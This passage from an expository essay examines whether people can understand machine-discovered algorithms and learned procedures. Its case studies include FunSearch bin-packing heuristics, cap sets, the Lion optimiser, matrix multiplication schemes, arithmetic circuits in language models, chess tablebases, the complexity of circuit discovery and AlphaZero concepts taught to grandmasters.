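They tried many values of *a* and *b* on each kind of problem. The best versions used slightly fewer bins than the programs that had inspired them:

| Problem | Best version | Average saving over FunSearch's program | Average saving over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20 to 100, capacity 150 | *a* = 5, *b* = 24, FirstFit | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull sizes, capacity 100 | *a* = 1, *b* = 21, WorstFit | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

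The saving is only 0.12 per cent, and Herrmann and Pallez describe the two as performing similarly. The bigger advantage of their rule is that people who know why it works can adapt it. If small items are rare and many items are still to come, a packer should avoid gaps that only a small item could fill, and *b* sets the minimum size of a useful gap. The researchers retuned the two numbers for several other distributions, and the best version beat every other heuristic they tested. All their experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues quote an estimate of 800 to 1,400 dollars for a single FunSearch experiment.

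The explanation also shows when the rule will fail. If every item is smaller than *b*, step 2 stops filling each bin while there is still room for more. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that the rule may then need as many as *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the optimal number of bins, where *c* is the capacity. For *c* = 150 and *b* = 24, that is up to 19 per cent more bins than necessary.

### Outside the training problems

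Sim and colleagues tested five of the evolved programs and five hand-designed heuristics on 6,064 other bin-packing problems from 12 data sets. BestFit came first overall, c12 second and c14 last. On average, BestFit used 5.85 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum (the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity), while c14 used 113.21 per cent more. c14 had done better than BestFit on Weibull problems like those it had evolved on, with 0.69 per cent excess bins against BestFit's 4.14 per cent on sequences of 5,000 items.

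Sim and colleagues retuned the constants in the programs with standard software and saw little change, so the constants weren't the main problem. They also generated 100 new problems for each of nine heuristics, chosen so that only that heuristic got the best result. On the 800 problems generated for the other heuristics, c14 came within 10 per cent of the best result only 6 per cent of the time, while BestFit always did.

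c12 probably held up so much better because most of the bins were large. In nine of the 12 data sets, the bins hold at least 1,000 units, and some hold more than a million, so nearly every placement leaves 22 units or more. Nearly every bin therefore scores 0.99, and the item goes to the first one in the list. This makes c12 behave like FirstFit with an occasional preference for a tight fit. Someone who understood c12 could have predicted this without running it, but predicting c14's collapse from its three lines would have been much harder.

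### How much did the programs contribute?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues proposed a cycle in which FunSearch generates a solution, researchers look for interesting features in it, and those features guide the next search. They didn't claim that people would understand each program at a glance. Herrmann and Pallez examined machine-made programs and found a simpler and better rule, and they accept that their work seems to support this cycle. They also accept that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them, since researchers normally search without knowing whether there is anything to find.

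But they deny that the language model supplied the idea, arguing that the patterns weren't explicit in the programs and emerged only from studying how the programs behaved. This is convincing for c14 but less so for c12, whose code contains both 7 and 21 as thresholds. Replacing those with *a* and *b* gives something very close to the final rule, so the machine seems to have provided a substantial hint as well as showing that an improvement was possible.

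An experiment could separate the two kinds of help. One group of specialists would get only the packing problem, a second would also learn that a saving of 2 or 3 per cent is possible, and a third would get c12. The difference between the last two groups' results would measure what people learned from the code.

Herrmann and Pallez also argue that the problem was easier than it looked. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so BestFit, a general-purpose heuristic, was a weak baseline. Other researchers seem to have learned little from the programs. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the heuristics FunSearch had produced. Several teams had evolved new ones instead.

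### A symmetry in the cap-set programs

FunSearch's results in pure mathematics are a better example of people learning from machine-discovered code. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. In the card game Set, where each card has four features with three possible values each, a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set. Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to *n* = 6.

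For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs produced a set of this size. The program's priorities depended on whether certain pairs of positions, mirrored around the list, held the same digit. The researchers used these "reflections" to write an explicit description of the whole set, and noticed that it resembled a known construction for *n* = 6.

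The researchers learned more from a related problem, in which the goal is to find an "admissible set", a kind of plan for combining small cap sets into large ones. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like a constant to the power *n*. FunSearch found an admissible set with 12 positions that slightly improved the best lower bound on this constant, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers saw in the code that the program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They then checked the set itself and found that it stayed the same when they rotated the three digits within any group.

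The definition doesn't require this symmetry, but the researchers restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. This left far fewer candidates and made it possible to search with up to 24 positions. The bound rose to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far from the proven upper limit of 2.756.

To make the symmetry easier to spot, the researchers had also rerun FunSearch with a small penalty for programs that gave high priority to lists the final set had to exclude. The new program was longer, but they found it clearer. A shorter program is evidently not always clearer, as in c14.

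The mathematicians had an easier job than Herrmann and Pallez in one respect. They needed only one useful regularity, which they could check exactly, and didn't have to explain the rest of the program or work out why symmetric sets can be so large.

### Lion

Lion is a machine-discovered optimiser for training neural networks. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it by making random changes to a program that began as AdamW, a standard optimiser designed by people (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). Their search didn't use a language model.

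The discovered program still needed editing. Software removed the statements that had no effect, and the researchers then dropped several mathematical functions after checking that performance didn't suffer. The program also kept two running averages, *m* and *v*, of the gradient *g*. With rounded constants, it updated them like this:

*m* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v*

new *v* = −0.1*g* + 1.1*m*

Putting the first line into the second gives new *v* = 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*, so a single ordinary average is enough. The program also divided *m* by the square root of *m*², which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. After these simplifications, with *m* now standing for the one stored average, Lion does the following for each weight *w*:

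*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

new *w* = *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

η sets the size of a step, and λ controls weight decay, the steady pull of the weights towards zero. If *m* is 0.5 and *g* is −3, then *c* is 0.15 and the sign is +1. A gradient of −0.3 would give the same sign and therefore the same step. Because only the sign of *c* counts, every weight moves by η at each step, apart from the decay. The steps are usually larger overall than AdamW's, so Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller η. Lion also uses less memory, because it stores one average per weight and AdamW stores two.

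The researchers could therefore simplify the program and describe how it behaves, but they had no full theory of what it was doing. Another team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), supplied one in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*. They proved that Lion minimises the network's error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The update keeps the weights within these limits. If *w* is greater than 1/λ, then λ*w* is greater than 1 and outweighs the sign, which is at least −1, so the weight shrinks. The theory also covers a family of related optimisers made by replacing the sign with other functions.

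It doesn't fully explain why Lion trains some networks better than AdamW does. Still, within a year people went from a cluttered program to a formula and then to a proof, much further than anyone got with c14. It surely helped that researchers already knew about the running averages, sign-based steps and weight decay that Lion uses.

### Familiar parts, unfamiliar arrangement

An algorithm made of familiar parts can still be hard to understand. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) evolved alternatives to the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an object such as a vehicle from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the object's next position, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the measured position. A quantity called the gain determines how far.

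When the noise was lopsided, which breaks one of the Kalman filter's assumptions, a search using a language model found a program with an average squared error of 0.56, compared with 1.62 for the ordinary filter. The program's code is recognisably a Kalman filter with a few changes, such as multiplying the gain by 0.85. Saketos and colleagues could easily see that the program relies more on its predictions and less on its measurements.

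Another search, which rearranged a fixed set of operations without a language model, reached an error of 0.60. Its program is six lines of addition, subtraction, matrix multiplication and matrix inversion. It begins by adding the variance of the measurement noise to the estimated position and speed, a sum with no obvious physical meaning. Saketos and colleagues write that explaining the program would take a detailed analysis, even though it contains only known building blocks. Both searches started from the ordinary Kalman filter, but only the language model's program still resembled it.

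### Fast matrix multiplication

Mathematicians have had mixed success with the schemes that machines have found for multiplying matrices. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, and the second has rows *e*, *f* and *g*, *h*, the top-left entry of the product is *ae* + *bg*. Strassen's scheme gets it from four of its seven products:

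(*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*) + *d*(*g* − *e*) − (*a* + *b*)*h* + (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The scheme needs fewer multiplications because each product is also used in other entries. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the brackets, but this doesn't show where the products came from. Applying the scheme to a 4 × 4 matrix divided into blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

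*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero that treats the search for matrix multiplication schemes as a single-player game. It found a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve later found one with 48 that works for complex numbers, as Saketos and colleagues note. To do this, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that finds schemes by numerical optimisation. The program produced the scheme as tables of coefficients, so reading its code doesn't explain the scheme.

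People have learned to modify these schemes. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications from 98 to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) soon reached 95 by transforming AlphaTensor's scheme until one multiplication became unnecessary. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) converted AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme, which uses complex numbers, into an equivalent one that uses only rational coefficients.

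People can know how to transform a scheme without knowing why it exists. For decades, Strassen's own scheme seemed to come from nowhere. In *Designing Strassen's algorithm*, Grochow and Moore (2017) derived it in a few lines from three vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Dumas and colleagues' conversion makes the 48-multiplication scheme more widely usable, but it starts from AlphaEvolve's coefficients and doesn't derive them from anything simpler.

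## Why do some learned procedures resist restatement?

Grochow and Moore published their short derivation of Strassen's scheme 48 years after Strassen found the scheme, so a procedure can go unexplained for a long time even though a simple explanation exists. Other procedures may have no simple explanation, or may have one that takes too many steps for a person to carry out. These causes are hard to tell apart for someone who is stuck.

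### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models can answer "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. Children learn a short algorithm for such problems. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether four language models had learned one too. They focused on Llama3-8B, which reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol.

To find which parts mattered, researchers ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. Very few neurons had much effect. In the second half of the network, where the answer takes shape, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough for the model to solve the problems correctly.

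Most of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to an answer with a particular remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. For 226 − 68, all three raise the score of 158, and no other number is raised by more than two.

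Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. When they switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that the pattern covered, and by less on other problems.

A faithful translation would therefore need nearly 3,000 entries for addition alone, and many would be approximate, because a neuron counted as a match if its overlap with the pattern exceeded 60 per cent. The reader would also need to know how strongly each neuron contributes to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right. The errors seemed to come from slightly weaker total support for the correct number.

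Later work supports part of this account. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core set of neurons that the models used in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. This is partly to be expected, since these neurons produce the answer, but it suggests that the heuristics aren't tied to one notation.

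*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use a more compact procedure, a version of the clock method from modular addition. The paper says a model places each number on a helix, a spiral that records its size and its position in repeating cycles, and combines the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*. A formula with nine parameters described some layers' activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. But finding a helix for the answer doesn't show how the model computed it. The clock and pizza methods also gave similar outputs by different steps, and many neurons that each respond to a range or a remainder could perhaps build a helix together. The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels of detail.

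The way a model reads numbers probably matters too. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their result might not hold for models that handle one digit at a time, because the methods people use depend on separating digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a model that writes its answer digit by digit, Qwen3-4B, while it added three ten-digit numbers. Because the model writes the leftmost digit first, it has to judge what will carry over from columns it hasn't reached yet. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

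Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the digit is 6, and the full answer is 651.

This account also explains the model's mistakes. If Φ is 0.98 and the model overestimates it by 0.03, the model carries 1 instead of 0 and writes a digit that is one too large. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, as Wen and colleagues observed. A short rule with some noise can produce unreliable arithmetic, so mistakes alone don't show that a model lacks a compact algorithm.

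All the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of 2026. There is good evidence that the Llama models use many overlapping heuristics, but nobody has shown that those heuristics have no shorter common description.

### Computations that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that short descriptions of learned procedures generally do not exist. His argument rests on computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes the quickest way to learn the outcome is to run every step. Even very simple programs can behave this way.

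Wolfram replaced neural networks with a grid of black and white cells, which is easier to look at. Each row follows from the row above, and each cell uses one of two fixed rules. The choices of rule correspond to a network's weights. To train the grid, he changed one cell's rule at random and kept the change if the result was no worse.

In one experiment, the pattern had to survive for exactly 50 steps and then die out. Random changes achieved this easily. Different runs found different solutions, most of which looked complicated and followed no recognisable plan. Wolfram could build a simple solution by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but training normally missed it.

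Wolfram concludes that training searches through a vast supply of complicated behaviour for some that does the job, rather than building a mechanism, much as someone might make a wall from whatever stones are lying around. If so, an observer can trace every step of a trained network but can't expect a general account of why it works. Wolfram adds that forcing machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using irreducible computation, and would probably take away much of its success.

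Training can build mechanisms. Some networks learned the clock method for modular addition, and Huang and colleagues extracted short programs from transformers. Lu and colleagues' formula performed as well as the network it replaced, so an algorithm can sometimes be made understandable without reducing its performance.

Differences between Wolfram's set-up and these cases may explain the disagreement. His only target was survival for 50 steps, with no unseen cases, so a lucky accident was as good as a general method. The addition networks were tested on sums absent from their training data, and weight decay discouraged memorising. Training may therefore find short algorithms mainly when one exists for the task and something in the process discourages complicated alternatives.

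A complicated appearance is also weak evidence of irreducibility. The table of won and lost Nim positions looks irregular to anyone who doesn't know the XOR rule. Wolfram expects his grids to be irreducible, but their appearance can't prove it.

However, most of the successful cases were tasks with known short algorithms, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as recognising faces or writing prose. Wolfram also allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", regular parts of an otherwise irreducible process. He could count every recovered algorithm as such a pocket, which makes his general claim hard to refute. It would be more informative to measure how much of a particular network's behaviour a short description can predict.

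### Short to write down, too long to carry out

In chess endgames, even an exact and short description can be useless to a player. An endgame tablebase is a complete table for positions with few pieces. Programs fill it in by working backwards from checkmate, so the rules of chess and a page or so of code describe the whole table. But nobody can run that code in their head, because there are more than 400 trillion positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. The longest forced checkmate among them takes 549 moves, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight.

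Players lack a description they can use at the board, and several strong players have looked for one. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook when the computer Belle defended from a tablebase. Textbooks considered this a routine win. Browne had 50 moves to win a position that perfect play wins in 31, but he failed because Belle defended in ways that people normally didn't. He studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the 50th move. He had learned enough to win but was still far from perfect play.

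The ending with two bishops against a knight proved more difficult. Chess books had long regarded one defensive set-up as a draw, until Ken Thompson's 1983 tablebase showed that the bishops nearly always win, in up to 66 moves. John Roycroft, an expert on composed endgames, studied the table for a long time and reported that he had only partly mastered the ending. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through wins of more than 200 moves in other endings and thought that a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner.

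John Nunn, also a grandmaster, had more success with rook and pawn against rook. He used a tablebase to write a book of rules, typical plans and exceptions for that ending. Players had studied it for centuries and named its key positions, which gave him a framework for the new results. Even so, his book reproduces the table only approximately, so that people can learn from it.

Someone may still find a concept that gives the 549-move win a usable description, as XOR does for Nim, but there is no reason why every exact solution should have such a description.

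Length could be a barrier for neural networks too. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written by another researcher after long discussions with Olah, reports that he believes people could turn a network into faithful, understandable code with enough effort. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. Programmers maintain the kernel, but each knows only part of it. An organisation might likewise be able to understand a translation of that size even if no one person could be taught all of it.

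### Small errors over a long game

A teacher can shorten a translation by accepting some errors, as Nunn did, but errors that look negligible for a single move matter much more over a whole game. If a rule chooses the same move as the original with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it matches the original for *n* moves in a row with probability *pⁿ*. For a game of 40 moves:

| Agreement per move | Games that match throughout |
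|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

At 99 per cent, the rule would follow a 549-move win to the end about 0.4 per cent of the time.

Real errors tend to cluster, for instance in one type of position. If 1 per cent of all moves in the original's 40-move games are mismatches, and they all fall in the same few games, as many as 99 per cent of games can match throughout. If no game has more than one mismatch, only 60 per cent of games match, so the 67 per cent figure is close to the worst case.

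A mismatch is often harmless. With Nim heaps of 4, 5 and 6, a player can win by reducing the 4 to 3, the 5 to 2 or the 6 to 1. Two perfect programs might disagree here every time and never lose a game, though the disagreement would matter to someone trying to predict the machine's next move. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 there is only one winning move, so a single mismatch gives the opponent a winning position. VIPER therefore weighted its training examples by how much a mistake would worsen the outcome. A fidelity score that counts all mismatches equally can't distinguish a rule whose mismatches are harmless from one whose mismatches lose games.

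### When the search itself is hard

Even if a network has a short and accurate explanation, finding it may take too much computation. Complexity theory calls a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete problems, a large class whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since even 60 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion billion combinations.

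Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to explanations of single decisions. They compared decision trees, linear rules (which add up weighted inputs and check the total against a threshold) and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear rule | Neural network |
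|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" here means that some method runs in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. "Hard" means that no such method works for all cases, unless the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong.

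Some of these questions are easy to answer for a linear rule because sorting the weights is enough. Suppose a rule returns yes when 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* is at least 3, and all three inputs are 1. We can find the smallest change that reverses the decision by switching off the inputs with the largest weights first. The total is still 3 without *a* but falls to 1 without *a* and *b*, so two inputs must change. We can find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a yes by keeping those with the largest weights first. Here *a* is enough, since it contributes 3 whatever the other inputs are.

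Networks have no such shortcut in general, because their neurons can act as logic gates. With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − *x*) computes "not *x*", and ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) computes "*x* and *y*". A network can therefore encode a logic puzzle, and a method that quickly explained every network would quickly solve all those puzzles.

The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear rules. But finding the smallest guarantee is hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as the most readable models. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they point out that whether trees rank above linear rules depends on the question asked.

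Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's interior. One task is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on its own. This is NP-complete for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to work for every possible input. The task remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

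Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between one input and all inputs partly explains why researchers keep finding circuits that match a network on a test set but fail on other inputs.

An easier problem, which is tractable, is to find any circuit that works, rather than the smallest, along with one neuron it can't do without. One can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and that neuron is essential to it, but many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which also remove components one by one, are solving something close to this easier problem.

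These worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast for every network, but they don't show whether a particular trained network is hard to explain. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete logic problems with software that exploits patterns in real examples, and Adolfi and colleagues note that some circuit problems can be converted into this kind of logic problem. They write that hardness "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, but they also think the experimental evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make the general problems easy.

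A researcher can avoid an enormous search by recognising an idea in the network, as Nanda did with the trigonometry in the addition network, but only if they already know the idea.

### Concepts that people don't use

Machines and people often rely on different features of the same problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give examples from image recognition, where networks have identified elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These features are odd but easy to put into words once someone has noticed them. The trigonometry in the addition network was also unexpected, but it was familiar mathematics. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is more worrying, because people can't do it unaided and may have no words for the features a network uses.

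Researchers can also miss an unfamiliar concept because they sort what they find into familiar categories. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristics by patterns that people can recognise. The 9 per cent of important neurons that fitted none of these heuristics showed no clear pattern on inspection. They may be noisy or follow a pattern that nobody has thought of.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his conjecture that interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models grow stronger. Very simple models, such as linear formulas, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that point, he expects the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly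 alien.

The post's only evidence for the rising part is Olah's finding that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. The two networks also differ in design, so strength may not be the reason. The post offers no evidence for the final fall, and its author suspects that it might not occur for people with AI assistance.

Other cases fit the curve poorly. The addition networks are tiny and can only add, yet they use a method few people would think of. The packing program c14 is three lines long and fails badly outside its own kind of problem, but it is still hard to follow. A system can evidently be alien to people without surpassing them. The 549-move checkmate is perfect play, the strongest chess possible, but it is weak evidence for the curve's final fall because it comes from a tablebase, which is only a list of results and contains no concepts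 that could be crisp or muddled.

A fair test would keep the task and the model design fixed, train models of increasing strength, and measure how well people predict each model's behavior after studying an explanation of it. Chess and Go would suit this test because their programs range from beginner to superhuman level. If Olah is right that the strongest models' concepts stay crisp, people may be able to learn them from well-chosen examples, much as they learn a new word.

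## Can people learn machine concepts that have no human name?

Chess is a good test because players have written down their ideas for centuries and programs have long been stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The players saw positions and AlphaZero's moves, without any explanation in words, and had to work out the ideas for themselves.

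McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although it had trained on no human games. But a search that starts from known concepts can't find new ones, so Schut and colleagues needed a method that uses no human labels.

### Finding a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one idea. It is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. Each activation is multiplied by its number and the results are added together. A high total means the concept is strongly present.

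To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and records how promising each one looks. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that it preferred and compared it with a line that it had rejected. They skipped pairs that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary. Then they looked for a vector *v* with

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

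where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying and adding as above. Among all the vectors that satisfy this, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

Here is an invented example with three activations instead of thousands. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so we also require a gap of at least 1.

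| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 0, 2, −1 |
| After two moves | 3, 4, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | −1, 2, 1 |

The smallest solution is (0, 0.5, 0). Only the second activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the other two have a weight of zero.

The real method adds conditions by including rejected lines that branch off later, for example after the first or second preferred move. It also has a version with the inequality reversed, for plans meant to prevent something. Even so, each layer the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, so some vector will nearly always separate the lines from a single position, and most of the vectors the method finds could be accidents.

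Schut and colleagues chose their starting positions to favour advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker, and kept positions where the two ranked different moves as best. The differences between the two versions must have arisen late in training.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

The first filter checks whether a vector applies beyond the position it came from. For each vector, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

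The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. The researchers used the latest version that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes, so it knew chess but apparently not the concept. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the test prototypes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

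After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They also did better on the concept than students trained on random positions. However, training on the prototypes also improved performance on random positions more than training on random positions did. So part of what students gained from the prototypes seems to have been general chess skill unrelated to the particular concept.

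This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, compares positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. The researchers ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which the activations vary. Then they tried to rebuild each concept vector from the *k* most important directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

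If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.2. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

AlphaZero's games use slightly more of the network's range than human games do. In one of the two layers searched, its positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions, even though the human positions were marginally more varied as inputs. But a pattern may be rare in human games because players know it and avoid it as too risky to calculate at the board. The novelty score measures what people play, which is only indirect evidence about what they understand.

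### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In a position from one of the surviving concepts, a grandmaster playing White chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero played the bishop to g5 instead. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway.

The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, though White seems to have gained nothing. Four moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the standard count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White then keeps developing without winning anything back at once, yet AlphaZero rates the position as better for White. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

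Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues think that combining them in a long-term sacrifice that depends on one small pawn move may be new. In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and five moves later offers a pawn right in front of its own king. The grandmaster called this pawn advance "not natural".

The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a great many good chess moves, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also looked for links with named concepts and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these narrow it down only a little. Nobody has a definition that a player could use, although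 the vector defines the concept exactly.

### Four grandmasters

The four players rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and each holds or has held a world championship title. They worked in three phases:

1. Each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

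The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. The players had a fixed time to learn the concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
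| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that minimum. A cruder test that only counts rises and falls is borderline, because if both were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5 per cent of the time. The researchers say the sample is small and describe the result as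 a proof of concept.

### A concept or a habit?

Even if the improvement is real, the players may have learned something much simpler than the concepts. After seeing a dozen puzzles where the natural move was wrong, a strong player might start the next set by distrusting the natural move. In a puzzle for another concept, for instance, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing a pawn with a rook, while AlphaZero moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. "Look for a quiet regrouping move" is a useful hint for several of the published puzzles, and a player can follow it without having learned any particular concept.

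Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They reply that players at this level already look for unusual ideas routinely, so such a hint should help them less than it would help weaker players. This is reasonable, but player 1 scored zero out of 12 at the start, so routine searching evidently wasn't enough for these puzzles.

Randomly assigning the puzzles protects against a final set made easier on purpose, but with four puzzles per concept, one set can still be easier by chance. Random assignment also doesn't separate the effect of the concept from the effect of practice, and the experiment has no control group that could. The vectors and filters affect the players only through the choice of puzzles, so the obvious comparison is with players who study the same number of puzzles chosen at random from AlphaZero's games. The researchers made this comparison for their machine students.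 Prototypes improved those students' play on unrelated positions too, so the same might well happen with people.

Testing each player on concepts they had not studied would also help. If a player who has studied concept A improves on A but not on B, a general change of style can't explain the difference. Because each player received a different set of concepts, suitable puzzles already exist. Recruiting more world champions is probably harder than finding puzzles.

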